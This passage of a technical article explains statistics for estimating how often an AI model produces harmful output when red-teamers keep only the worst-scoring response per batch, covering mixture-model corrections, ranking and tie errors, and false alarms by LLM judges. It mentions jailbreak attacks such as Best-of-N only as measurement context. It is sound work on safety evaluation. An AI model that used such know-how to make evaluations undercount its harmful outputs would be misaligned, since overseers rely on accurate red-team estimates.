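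A plan of this kind can make two mistakes: it can reject a good shipment or accept a bad one. To design it, one chooses a low defect rate that should usually pass, a high rate that should usually fail, and a tolerable error probability for each. A handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the equations for finding a sample size and acceptance number that meet these targets. They use the binomial probability of seeing at most *c* defects in *n* inspections. For nominated maxima, the only change is to use *q* in place of *p*:

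probability of passing = sum from *d* = 0 to *c* of C(*n*, *d*) · *q*^*d* · (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *d*)

Here C(*n*, *d*) is the number of ways to choose which *d* of the *n* batches fail.

Jafari Jozani and Mirkamali (2010) developed plans of this type in *Improved attribute acceptance sampling plans based on maxima nomination sampling*. They found that their plans could separate good shipments from bad ones more sharply than plans based on random samples, even with fewer inspections and a higher acceptance number.

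Fallahnezhad, Qazvini and Abessi (2018) extend this work and give worked examples in *Designing an economical acceptance sampling plan in the presence of inspection errors*. In one plan, the inspector draws seven sets of seven items, examines the worst-looking item in each set, and accepts the shipment if at most three of the seven examined items are defective. The plan is meant to accept shipments with 1% defective items and reject those with 20%. With perfect inspection, it rejects the good shipment less than 0.1% of the time and accepts the bad one 3.9% of the time. If the inspector fails 5% of good items and passes 10% of defective ones, these probabilities rise to about 0.4% and 10%. Fallahnezhad and colleagues found no plan based on random sampling that met their requirements with 20 or fewer inspections.

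Accepting a shipment when three of seven inspected items are defective is less careless than it sounds, because each inspected item was the worst of seven. Three failures in seven therefore correspond to an estimated defect rate of about 7.7% among all items, which lies between the two targets.

A red team would probably want stricter limits. Suppose a developer wants to pass a model with a 1% candidate failure rate and reject one with a 3% rate. The developer could test 50 batches of ten and pass the model if at most eight batches fail. With correct ranking and labels, this plan would wrongly reject the 1% model 4.6% of the time and wrongly pass the 3% model 6.3% of the time. Testing random candidates would require roughly 460 labels to do as well. If the developer instead applied the 3% limit directly to the 50 kept cases, the test would allow only one failure and would reject the 1% model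 96% of the time.

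## What the kept case says about the discarded ones

The failure-rate estimate above requires a harmful-or-harmless label for every kept case. Suppose instead that a log contains only harm scores, and that harmful and harmless candidates can have the same score. Jafari Jozani and Wang show how to estimate the share of a rare, high-scoring class from such data using a few labeled examples. Their method also gives the expected number of rare-class members among each batch's unselected candidates.

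They treat the population as a mixture of two classes. In red-teaming, the common class would be the harmless candidates, which mostly score low, and the rare class would be the harmful ones, which mostly score high. Let *ε* be the share of the rare class. It equals the candidate failure rate *p* if that class consists of exactly the harmful candidates. Write *f*₀ and *F*₀ for the density and distribution function of scores in the common class, and *f*₁ and *F*₁ for those in the rare class. The whole population then has

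*f*(*x*) = (1 − *ε*) · *f*₀(*x*) + *ε* · *f*₁(*x*)

*F*(*x*) = (1 − *ε*) · *F*₀(*x*) + *ε* · *F*₁(*x*)

Substituting these into the density of a nominated maximum gives the mixture likelihood for one batch:

*g*(*x*) = *k* · [(1 − *ε*) · *f*₀(*x*) + *ε* · *f*₁(*x*)] · [(1 − *ε*) · *F*₀(*x*) + *ε* · *F*₁(*x*)]^(*k* − 1)

The first bracket allows the kept candidate to belong to either class, and the second does the same for each of the other *k* − 1 candidates. If each class follows a known type of distribution, such as the normal distribution, the tester can look for the share, means and spreads that make the whole log most probable.

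### Why one hidden label is not enough

Statisticians usually fit a mixture by treating each observation as if it had a hidden class label. This works for random draws because each observation is a single candidate, so one label is enough. The obvious extension to nominated data is to give each maximum a hidden label too.

Jafari Jozani and Wang prove that this fails. With a single label per batch, the usual construction assigns all *k* members to the class of the maximum. The likelihood of a batch becomes

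*k* · [(1 − *ε*)^*k* · *f*₀(*x*) · *F*₀(*x*)^(*k* − 1) + *ε*^*k* · *f*₁(*x*) · *F*₁(*x*)^(*k* − 1)]

For batches of two, multiplying out the correct likelihood gives four terms, one for each case: both candidates are common, both are rare, a rare one outscores a common one, or a common one outscores a rare one. The single-label version keeps only the first two terms, so it leaves out every mixed batch.

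When harm is rare, nearly every batch with a harmful member is mixed. With a rare share of 5% and batches of five, about 23% of batches contain at least one rare candidate, but only about one in 3 million contains only rare candidates. A method that doesn't allow for mixed batches treats each rare maximum as the top of an all-rare batch, and the only way to make such batches more probable is to raise the estimate of *ε*.

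If the classes don't overlap and *x* of the *n* maxima are harmful, the single-label likelihood is proportional to *ε*^(*kx*) · (1 − *ε*)^(*k*(*n* − *x*)), which is largest at *ε* = *x*/*n*. The estimate therefore rises to the share of harmful cases among the maxima. In the running example it would be 19%, the same figure the correction was supposed to replace.

Jafari Jozani and Wang illustrate the error with 20 simulated maxima from batches of three, where the high-scoring class makes up 60% of the population. The correct likelihood peaks at 46% and the single-label version at 84%. They call the correct estimate close to the truth, although it is 14 points too low. With only 20 maxima, a miss of that size can easily be chance. More data would shrink it but would not remove the single-label error, because that method maximizes the wrong function.

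### One label and one count

Their remedy is to give each batch two hidden variables. *Z* is 1 if the kept candidate belongs to the rare class and 0 if it belongs to the common class. *V* is the number of rare-class members among the other *k* − 1 candidates. Summing the likelihood over every combination of *Z* and *V* gives the correct formula, which includes the mixed batches.

Given a kept score *x*, the expected values of the two variables are

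E[*Z*] = *ε* · *f*₁(*x*) / *f*(*x*)

E[*V*] = (*k* − 1) · *ε* · *F*₁(*x*) / *F*(*x*)

The formula for *Z* uses densities because the tester knows the kept candidate's exact score, while the formula for *V* uses distribution functions because the tester knows only that each discarded candidate scored *x* or less.

E[*Z*] + E[*V*] is the expected number of rare-class members in the whole batch. Adding this up over all *n* batches and dividing by the number of candidates gives a new estimate of the rare share:

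new *ε* = sum over batches of (E[*Z*] + E[*V*]) / (*nk*)

The divisor is *nk* because the numerator counts members of complete batches. Dividing by *n* would treat each batch as a single candidate.

The difficulty is that the two expectations depend on *ε*, which is what the tester wants to find. The expectation-maximization algorithm, or EM, deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose starting values for the rare share and for the mean and spread of each class. Jafari Jozani and Wang get theirs by sorting the kept scores into two clusters.
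2. Use the current values to calculate E[*Z*] and E[*V*] for every batch.
3. Add them up and divide by *nk* to update the rare share.
4. Update the means and spreads. A kept score counts toward each class according to the probability that it belongs there, and the unselected candidates count through the fact that they scored no higher. This step needs a numerical search.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the likelihood has almost ceased to improve.

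An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood (Li, Zhou and Wang, 2024, *Gaussian Mixture Model with Rare Events*). But EM can still stop at a local maximum, so a careful tester tries several starting points.

The loop also works on the 200 batches of ten with yes-or-no labels, where each round is one line of arithmetic. Only the 38 failing batches contain harmful candidates. If *p* is the current estimate of the rate, each failing batch contains 10*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰) of them on average. Starting from the naive 19%, that is about 2.16 per failing batch, or 82 in total. Dividing by 2,000 gives a new estimate of 4.1%. Further rounds give 2.28%, 2.10% and then 2.09%, where the estimate settles, matching the result from taking the tenth root.

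### Two kept scores, worked through

Suppose 5% of candidates belong to the rare class, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. Scores in the common class have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before seeing any scores, we expect 0.25 rare-class members in a batch of five and 0.20 among any four of its candidates.

If the kept case scores 2, the densities at that point are 0.109 for the rare class and 0.054 for the common class. Weighting them by 5% and 95% gives

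E[*Z*] = 0.00547 / (0.00547 + 0.05129) = 0.096

A rare candidate scores 2 or less 9.1% of the time, and a common one 97.7% of the time. For the other four candidates this gives

E[*V*] = 4 × 0.00456 / (0.00456 + 0.92839) = 0.020

The batch is therefore expected to contain about 0.12 rare-class members.

If the kept case scores 5, it almost certainly belongs to the rare class, because a common candidate would hardly ever score that high. E[*Z*] is 0.9999. A rare candidate scores 5 or less 74.8% of the time, so

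E[*V*] = 4 × 0.03738 / (0.03738 + 0.95000) = 0.151

The expected number for the whole batch is about 1.15. The table adds three other scores.

| Score of the kept case | Probability that it is rare | Expected rare members among the other four | Expected rare members in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.053 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.103 | 1.09 |
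| 5 | 99.99% | 0.151 | 1.15 |

The third column never reaches 0.20, the number expected before anyone looked at the scores. A high maximum is therefore no evidence that the rest of its batch is worse than usual. It only allows for other high scores, which a low maximum would mostly rule out. This is because the draws are independent, so the maximum gives no information about the other scores except that they can't exceed it. But if all five candidates were attempts at the same dangerous request, a harmful maximum could well mean that the others were harmful too.

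In this example, when a batch's maximum is 5, each discarded candidate below it has a 3.8% chance of belonging to the rare class, compared with 5% for a fresh draw from the generator. A tester looking for more harmful outputs would therefore do better to generate new candidates than to check the discarded ones from the batch with the worst result.

*Finite Mixture Modeling, Classification and Statistical Learning with Order Statistics* (Hatefi, Reid and colleagues, 2020) derives related results for samples in which only some of the ranked values are known, including a formula for the chance that at least *m* members below an observed value belong to a given class. Here, the formula gives a 14% chance that at least one of the four candidates below a maximum of 5 is rare, and a 0.8% chance that at least two are.

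One rule for classifying the unobserved members assigns each to its most probable class. Every candidate below the same maximum has the same probability of being rare, so the rule classifies them all the same way. If each of the four discarded candidates in a batch has a 3.8% chance of being rare, the rule classifies all four as common. In 200 such batches we would expect 50 rare candidates, with about 44 kept and 6 discarded, and the rule would misclassify all 6. The kept scores can be used to estimate how many of the 800 discarded candidates are harmful, but not which ones. Identifying them would require something recorded about each candidate, such as its own score.

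### How the method did in simulations

Jafari Jozani and Wang tested the method on simulated populations like the one just described. They used 27 settings, combining rare shares of 2%, 5% and 10%, rare-class means of 3, 4 and 5, and standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2. They ran each setting 500 times for batches of two, three, five and eight. Each run had 100 or 200 unlabeled maxima, plus 20 labeled cases from the common class and 10 from the rare class.

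The rival method treated the maxima as random draws, and the paper's tables don't include the single-label version of EM. *On fractionally-supervised classification with nominated samples*, Wang's 2021 master's thesis, compares that version with the one that uses proper hidden variables and reports that the latter gives more efficient estimates.

The enrichment ratio is the rare class's share among the kept cases divided by its share in the population. For the population in the worked example, Jafari Jozani and Wang report ratios of 2.3 for batches of two and 6.2 for batches of eight. The 2.3 is too high to be an average over kept cases. A batch of two contains on average twice as many rare candidates as a single draw, so keeping one candidate per batch can at most double the rare share. A tighter limit is the share of batches that contain a rare candidate, since only those batches can yield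 a rare kept case.

| Batch size | Reported enrichment | Highest possible | Recalculated from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.95 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.85 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.52 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 6.73 | 6.4 |

Keeping the highest values from a batch can give a better estimate of how common a high-scoring class is than keeping the same number at random. Hatefi and colleagues found this benefit in a design where they drew 30 values and kept several, rather than only the highest. When the kept values had class labels and the high-scoring class had a 20% share, the typical error in the estimated share was 8 percentage points for the top eight values and 13 for eight random values. When the class had a 65% share, the top eight labeled values did worse, with an error of 26 points against 16 for random values. Without class labels, the top eight did better at every share tested, including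 65%, where their error was 17 points against 21 for random values.

Jafari Jozani and Wang score classification with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 when the estimated grouping matches the true one and about 0 when the match is no better than chance. With 200 unlabeled maxima and slightly noisy ranking, the corrected method's average ARI over the 27 settings was 0.805 for batches of two and 0.777 for batches of eight. The uncorrected method's average fell from 0.678 for batches of two to 0.010 for batches of eight. In the larger batches it caught all the rare cases, but only because it labeled almost every kept case as rare.

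Its estimates of the rare share were also far too high. The table shows three of the settings, all with batches of three and a rare-class standard deviation of 1.5. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and chance variation.

| True rare share | Rare-class mean | Average estimate, uncorrected | Average estimate, corrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
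| 2% | 3 | 90% | 2.3% | 3.7 points |
| 5% | 4 | 41% | 4.8% | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 5 | 42% | 10.0% | 1.4 points |

Enrichment explains only part of these errors. In the middle row, about 14% of the kept cases are rare, yet the uncorrected estimate is 41%. Much of the excess probably arises because both methods treated the common class as known, with a mean of 0. The highest of three common candidates scores about 0.85 on average, and the highest of eight about 1.4. The uncorrected method can't shift the common class upward to fit these maxima, so it assigns many of them to the rare class. In the same setting, it estimated the rare-class mean at about 2.4 when the true value was 4, which is consistent with this explanation. A tester who also estimated the common class from the log would probably find a smaller bias, so the simulations may overstate the error caused by ignoring nomination.

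The corrected method is nearly unbiased, but a single estimate can still be poor. In the top row, the typical error is almost twice the share being estimated. In the middle row, the mixture method's error is 2.1 points with slightly noisy ranking. Labeling all 200 kept cases and applying the root formula would give a standard error of about 0.9 points if ranking and labels were perfect. The mixture method is therefore mainly useful when labeling the kept cases is impossible or too expensive.

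### The breast-cancer data

Jafari Jozani and Wang also tried the method on measurements from 569 breast biopsies, of which 212 were malignant. They simulated nomination by forming groups by computer and picking the case with the largest cell-nucleus radius in each group, then used the logarithm of that case's nucleus area as the score. They fairly describe this as an illustration of the design correction. It shows how the method performs on real measurements, whose distributions are not exactly normal, but it cannot show whether the assumptions hold in a real nominated sample.

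Each of the 500 runs used 20 labeled cases per class and 80 unlabeled ones. The paper compares the two methods only for batches of four, at the setting where the corrected method did best.

| Measure | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the diagnosis (ARI) | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| Cases misclassified | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Malignant cases detected | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| Benign cases correctly cleared | 88.5% | 95.3% |
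| Balanced accuracy | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.968 | 0.968 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. The methods tie on AUC because both use a single measurement and score larger nuclei as more suspicious, so they rank the cases in practically the same order. The correction changes only the cutoff, which detects more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

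Balanced accuracy, the average of the two detection rates, is slightly higher for the uncorrected method. But the corrected method makes fewer mistakes overall, because the error rates in the table imply that roughly three-quarters of the nominated sample was malignant, and the extra malignant cases it detects outnumber its extra false alarms. In a sample with the natural mix of cases, the uncorrected cutoff would have produced fewer errors.

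The paper's interpretation of the estimated class share is harder to accept. Jafari Jozani and Wang take the corrected estimate in this setting, 31%, to be a class's share of the nominated sample rather than of the natural one. But *ε* in their likelihood is the population share, and dividing by *nk* is meant to recover it. The population reading also fits the numbers better. If 31% is the malignant share, as the paper's ordering of the classes implies, it is close to the 37% in the full data and far from the three-quarters in the nominated sample. On this reading the method worked roughly as it should, although its estimate was about 6 points too low. A red team that accepted the paper's interpretation might correct the estimate a second time and end up far below the true rate.

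### What the tester must already know

The labeled examples come from an approach that *Fractionally-Supervised Classification* (Vrbik and McNicholas, 2013) developed for random samples. The approach weights labeled and unlabeled cases separately in the likelihood, so that a small labeled sample still influences the estimates when the unlabeled sample is large.

Obtaining those examples could take more labeling than the method saves. Each of Jafari Jozani and Wang's labeled cases is the highest of *k* candidates from one class, so with batches of three, ten labeled rare cases require 30 rare candidates. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a tester would need to label about 600 random candidates to find that many. Those 600 labels alone would estimate the harmful share with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which is more accurate than the mixture method was in the comparable simulation.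 A tester who already has an archive of harmful outputs would need less new labeling, but the archive's scores must follow the same distribution as those of harmful outputs from the current generator.

In the breast-cancer runs, the labels had too little influence when unlabeled cases were given the highest weight. The misclassification rate rose above 83% and AUC fell to about 0.04. An AUC that low means the method still separated the classes well but swapped their names. ARI, which doesn't depend on the names, stayed between 0.47 and 0.55. A red team could likewise divide its log sensibly but report the harmless share as the harmful one.

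Estimating without labels has other problems, even with ordinary random samples. Li and colleagues prove that EM can become extremely slow as one class becomes rare, and that a partly labeled sample can speed it up considerably. A slow run can look finished too early because each step changes the likelihood so little. Langevin (2026), in *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*, found that maximum-likelihood estimates of mixtures, including the class shares, can be badly biased in finite samples. The bias grows as the classes overlap, so red-teaming estimates are least reliable when the judge gives harmful and harmless outputs similar scores.

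The assumed shape of each class's distribution matters too. Nominated data come largely from the upper tail, where a wrong shape can make extreme values from the ordinary class look like members of the rare one. *A finite mixture model approach to regression under covariate misclassification* (2016) reports that, in simulations with random samples, slightly heavy tails did little harm to a normal mixture, but heavier ones caused small biases and more variable estimates. This is probably because extreme high values tend to be assigned to the class with the higher mean. Keeping only maxima would increase the proportion of such values in the data.

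The formulas also assume continuous scores, but language-model judges often use a short scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of responses from 1 to 9. When they took each judge's most probable score, GPT-4o tied the two responses in 17% of pairs and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 35%. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, produces a nearly continuous score and was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

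If the log contains only whole-number scores, the tester can replace the density of the maximum with the probability that the maximum equals *t*, which is *F*(*t*)^*k* − *F*(*t* − 1)^*k*. The expected counts must also change, because a discarded candidate may have the same score as the kept one.

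## When the top-scoring case is not the most harmful

The correction assumes that the judge ranks and labels outputs correctly, but a judge can get either wrong. It makes a ranking error when the candidate it keeps is not the most harmful in the batch, and a label error when it calls a harmless output harmful or a harmful one harmless.

These mistakes tend to push the estimate in opposite directions. A ranking error can discard a harmful candidate and keep a harmless one, so the batch looks clean and the estimated failure rate is too low. False alarms raise the estimate by counting clean batches as failures. The estimate falls when the judge misses harmful outputs, but when harm is rare, there are far more harmless outputs to flag by mistake than harmful ones to miss.

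### Ranking by a noisy score

Statisticians often study ranking errors with a model that Dell and Clutter published in 1972. Each candidate has a true value *Y*, which the judge cannot observe exactly. The judge ranks the batch by a noisy score instead:

*Q* = *ρ* · (*Y* − *μ*)/*σ* + √(1 − *ρ*²) · *E*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *Y*, and *E* is standard normal noise independent of *Y*. The two weights make the correlation between *Q* and *Y* equal to *ρ*. The judge's ranking is perfect at *ρ* = 1 and random at *ρ* = 0.

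Jafari Jozani and Wang used this model to test their hidden-composition method. They kept the candidate with the highest *Q* in each batch of three, recorded its true *Y*, and fitted the mixture as if the ranking had been perfect. The table shows averages over their 27 settings, with 200 unlabeled maxima in each run.

| Correlation *ρ* | Agreement with the true classes (ARI) | Average bias in the rare share | Typical error in the rare share |
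|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.796 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.85 | 0.803 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.60 | 0.816 | 0.8 points | 5.4 points |

Noisy ranking affects classification little because classification depends mainly on each kept case's own score, which is correct however the case was chosen. The rare share estimate also depends on the assumption that no discarded candidate scored higher, which noisy ranking violates. Jafari Jozani and Wang emphasize how well their method tolerates ranking noise, which is fair for classification but less so for the rare share. The true rare share averages 5.7% over these settings, and at *ρ* = 0.60 the typical error is nearly that large. The average bias is small, but a tester with only one log cannot average out the error.

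The average bias of the method that ignores nomination falls from 60 points to 22 as ranking gets worse, because the top-scoring cases become more like random draws.

In the earlier worked example, the rare class makes up 5% of candidates and scores about 4 on average. If a batch of ten contains one rare candidate, a red team that ranks candidates perfectly keeps it about 94% of the time. The rest of the time, a common candidate scores higher. With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.85, the team keeps the rare candidate about 86% of the time, and with *ρ* = 0.60, about 64%.

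### What a lost case does to the estimate

Suppose 2% of candidates are harmful and batches hold ten. About 18.3% of batches then contain at least one harmful candidate. If the kept case is harmful in only 70% of those batches, the tester sees failures in 12.8% of all batches, and the correction returns

1 − (1 − 0.128)^(1/10) = 0.0136

The estimate is about 1.4% instead of 2%. More batches would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

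Ranking errors also raise the upper bound when a test finds no harmful outputs. With 200 clean batches of ten and perfect ranking, the 95% upper bound on *p* was 0.15%. If the judge ranks a harmful output first in only 70% of the batches that contain one, the bound rises to 0.21%.

A tester who knows the 70% figure can correct the estimate by dividing 12.8% by 0.7, which recovers the 18.3%. But the tester can't get that figure from the kept labels, because 12.8% of batches would also show a failure with a perfect ranker and a candidate failure rate of 1.4%. The tester needs outside evidence, such as random checks of unselected candidates.

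### Letting the judge declare a tie

Some ranking errors happen because the ranker has to choose between candidates it can't tell apart. Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues deal with this through partial nomination, which lets the ranker declare a tie. The ranker then keeps one of the tied candidates at random and records how many were tied.

For maxima, let *J* be the number of harmful candidates in a batch, and suppose *r* candidates tie for the top. If these really are the *r* most harmful, the kept one is harmful with probability

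*h*ᵣ(*p*) = [P(*J* ≥ 1) + P(*J* ≥ 2) + … + P(*J* ≥ *r*)] / *r*

The random pick is equally likely to be the worst candidate, the second worst, and so on down to the *r*th worst. The second worst is harmful only if the batch contains at least two harmful candidates. Without a tie, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If all *k* candidates tie, it reduces to *p*, because the kept case is then a random draw from the batch. With *p* = 2% and batches of ten, the kept case is harmful 18.3% of the time without a tie, 10.0% with a two-way tie and 6.7% with a three-way tie.

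Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues give two estimators of *p*. The simpler one averages *h*ᵣ(*p*) over the recorded ties and finds the *p* at which this average equals the observed share of harmful kept cases. The other treats the batches with each tie size as a separate binomial sample and finds the *p* that makes all the samples together most probable. They prove that this second, maximum-likelihood estimator is at least as precise as the first in large samples, although the gain is small.

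Suppose a log has 200 batches of ten cases, of which 100 have a single top-scoring case, 60 have a two-way tie for the top score and 40 have a three-way tie. If the true harmful-output rate is 2%, about 13.5% of the kept cases should be harmful. From that share, the ordinary tenth-root formula would estimate the rate at 1.4%, while the tie formula would correctly estimate it at 2%.

Results were worse on real data. Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a US health survey of women aged 50 and over, of whom 6.1% had osteoporosis. They ranked each group by body-mass category or by decade of age. Both measures produce many ties, and their correlations with bone density are only about 0.47 in absolute value. The table gives the maximum-likelihood results for body-mass ranking. Efficiency compares mean squared error with that of simple random sampling, so it includes bias as well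 as chance variation.

| Women measured | Group size | Average estimate (true value 6.1%) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5.1% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.4% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.2% | 1.2 |

Ranking by age gave similar results, with a highest efficiency of 3.7. Akbari Ghamsari and colleagues say that the estimators slightly underestimate the prevalence, but with groups of five the estimate is nearly a third too low. The likely cause is ranking errors not declared as ties, since weight and age only partly predict the condition of a woman's bones. Larger samples reduce chance variation but not this bias, so the advantage over random sampling shrinks as the sample grows. Extrapolating the figures for groups of five suggests that random sampling would overtake partial nomination at roughly 125 measurements.

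A language-model judge that scores from 1 to 5 can give several candidates the same top score, so the software should log how many tied. The formula uses the number of tied candidates but ignores their score. It therefore treats the kept case as a random draw from the whole population whether ten refusals all score 1 or ten dangerous answers all score 5. When only two or three candidates tie, labeling all of them is safer than modeling the tie.

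### False alarms rise to the top

If the same judge selects the worst output and labels it, it will tend to select its own false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags each harmless output with probability 1%, independently of the others, and always keeps a flagged output when there is one. A batch of ten harmless outputs then produces a false failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With batches of 392, as in the Llama 2 attack, a model that never produced anything harmful would be recorded as failing on about 98% of batches.

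The root formula undoes this accumulation but leaves the original error in place. It converts a 9.6% batch failure rate to 1%, the rate at which the judge flags individual candidates. Removing that 1% requires a second correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening.

It needs two facts about the judge. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless outputs that it clears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for language-model judges by writing the flagged share, *a*, as the sum of true and false alarms:

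*a* = *Se* · *p* + (1 − *Sp*) · (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*p* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the running example, the judge flagged 38 of 200 kept cases, and the tenth root put the flagged share of all candidates at 2.09%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99,

*p* = (0.0209 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.012

The estimated failure rate drops from 2.1% to 1.2%.

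The order of the two steps depends on whether the judge labeled every case or only the kept ones. Suppose instead that a scoring program had ranked the batches perfectly, and that a separate judge with the same error rates had then labeled only the 200 kept cases. Each batch would have one chance of a false alarm instead of ten. The tester should then apply Rogan–Gladen to the 19% first, giving 20.2%, and take the root afterward, giving 2.2%. The same 38 failures can therefore support an estimate of 1.2% or 2.2%, and the tester can't tell which is right if the log doesn't record how the judging worked.

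### Why the errors must be independent

Both calculations multiply probabilities, which assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. The first calculation needs the mistakes within a batch to be independent, given which candidates are harmful. If a judge misreads one topic and each batch covers a single topic, false alarms cluster in the same batches. In the extreme case, all ten candidates in a batch get false alarms together, so only 1% of harmless batches wrongly fail, instead of 9.6%, and the correction subtracts far too much.

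The second calculation assumes that the labeling judge's mistakes are independent of the selection. But two models trained on similar data may misclassify the same harmless answers as harmful. The scoring program then gives the highest scores to harmless outputs that the labeling judge will also misclassify. If their mistakes coincide completely, the labeling judge adds nothing and the false-failure rate returns to 9.6%. Specificity measured on random harmless outputs therefore probably overstates the judge's specificity on the harmless outputs that are kept.

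The error rates must also hold for outputs other than those used to measure them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

### How well the tester must know the judge

When harm is rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity in the running example were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the estimate would be 0.1% instead of 1.2%. Measuring a specificity of 0.99 to within 0.005 takes about 1,500 human-labeled harmless outputs, several times the number of labels in the original test.

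Two studies outside safety testing estimated specificity from fewer labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the rate at which models recommend titles missing from a catalog. For one catalog, it had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 94 negative cases, of which its judge cleared 91. It sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases. It also computes confidence intervals by resampling the judge's error rates together with the data, which a red team should do too.

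A judge can also flag too few cases for the formula to work. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an audit of agents that handle customer transactions, the judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the corrected rate was zero or below regardless of the sensitivity assumed for the judge.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, causes a separate difficulty. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, and when it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires a judge that flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones. Judges of adversarial outputs sometimes meet this requirement only narrowly.

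### How accurate judges are on harmful output

The 0.90 and 0.99 used above are generous. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards, and compared a panel of automated judges with human labels on 859 responses. The panel missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones, the best balance among the panels they tried.

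Their main results are inconsistent with that second figure. The panel called 11.1% of responses unsafe without attacks and 18.7% with them. If it had flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses, it should have flagged at least that share of all responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns the 18.7% into an impossible −42%. The panel must have behaved differently on the benchmark than on the responses used to check it, so the measured error rates can't be used to correct the published unsafe-response rates. Maple and colleagues warn against reading those rates as precise and rely more on comparisons between models.

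Smaller checks found fewer false alarms. For *SARSteer* (2025), a defense for models that process speech, human reviewers labeled 500 outputs. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe outputs and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related material, such as an explanation of the danger.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses, but these appear to be shares of all 270. Based on the reported precision, the judge flagged about 13% of the harmless responses and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. Using the reported 3.7% in the Rogan–Gladen correction would therefore subtract too little for false positives.

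*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on ordinary, benign prompts, judges flagged 352 of 1,435 responses, about 7.8 times as many as humans considered harmful.

The last column of the table shows how often a batch of ten harmless outputs would contain at least one false alarm at each judge's error rate, if the errors were independent.

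| Source | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless batches of ten with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 37.9% | 16.4% | 99% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, benign prompts | 23.4% | 42.2% | 93% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| *Safe in the Future* | about 13% | about 13% | 76% |

The most relevant audit for nominated maxima is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), because it looked only at outputs that a judge had already picked out. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests and five attack methods, and an automated judge scored the results. Humans then labeled 6,642 outputs that the judge had called harmful. Only 1,437, or 22%, really were. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

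Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. They might do better on everything a model produces, since the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals from this subset. But selecting by score also removes obvious refusals from a red-teaming log, leaving the outputs that are hardest to judge.

The audit also suggests that judges don't err independently. Three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore help little. Best-of-N, one of the attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false positives.

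With error rates like these, the double correction loses most of its value. Suppose a judge flags 13% of harmless outputs and misses 13% of harmful ones, and the true failure rate is 2%. Even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected estimate from 200 batches of ten has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.34 points with a perfect judge.

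A person who labels the kept cases can reject a false alarm but can't recover a harmful candidate that the false alarm displaced. If the same judge picks at random among the candidates it flags, and a batch of ten contains one harmful candidate, the reviewer will see that candidate only about half the time. With a true rate of 2%, a reviewer who labels every kept case correctly will find harm in about 9.5% of batches, and the tenth-root formula will give an estimate of 1%.

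## Repeated attempts at the same request

Even with perfect ranking and labels, the correction fails if the members of a batch are not independent draws. Many red teams break this condition because, for each batch, they send a single request to the model *N* times and keep the worst response. All *N* candidates then share that request's failure probability *θ*, so harmful responses cluster in the batches whose requests have a high *θ*.

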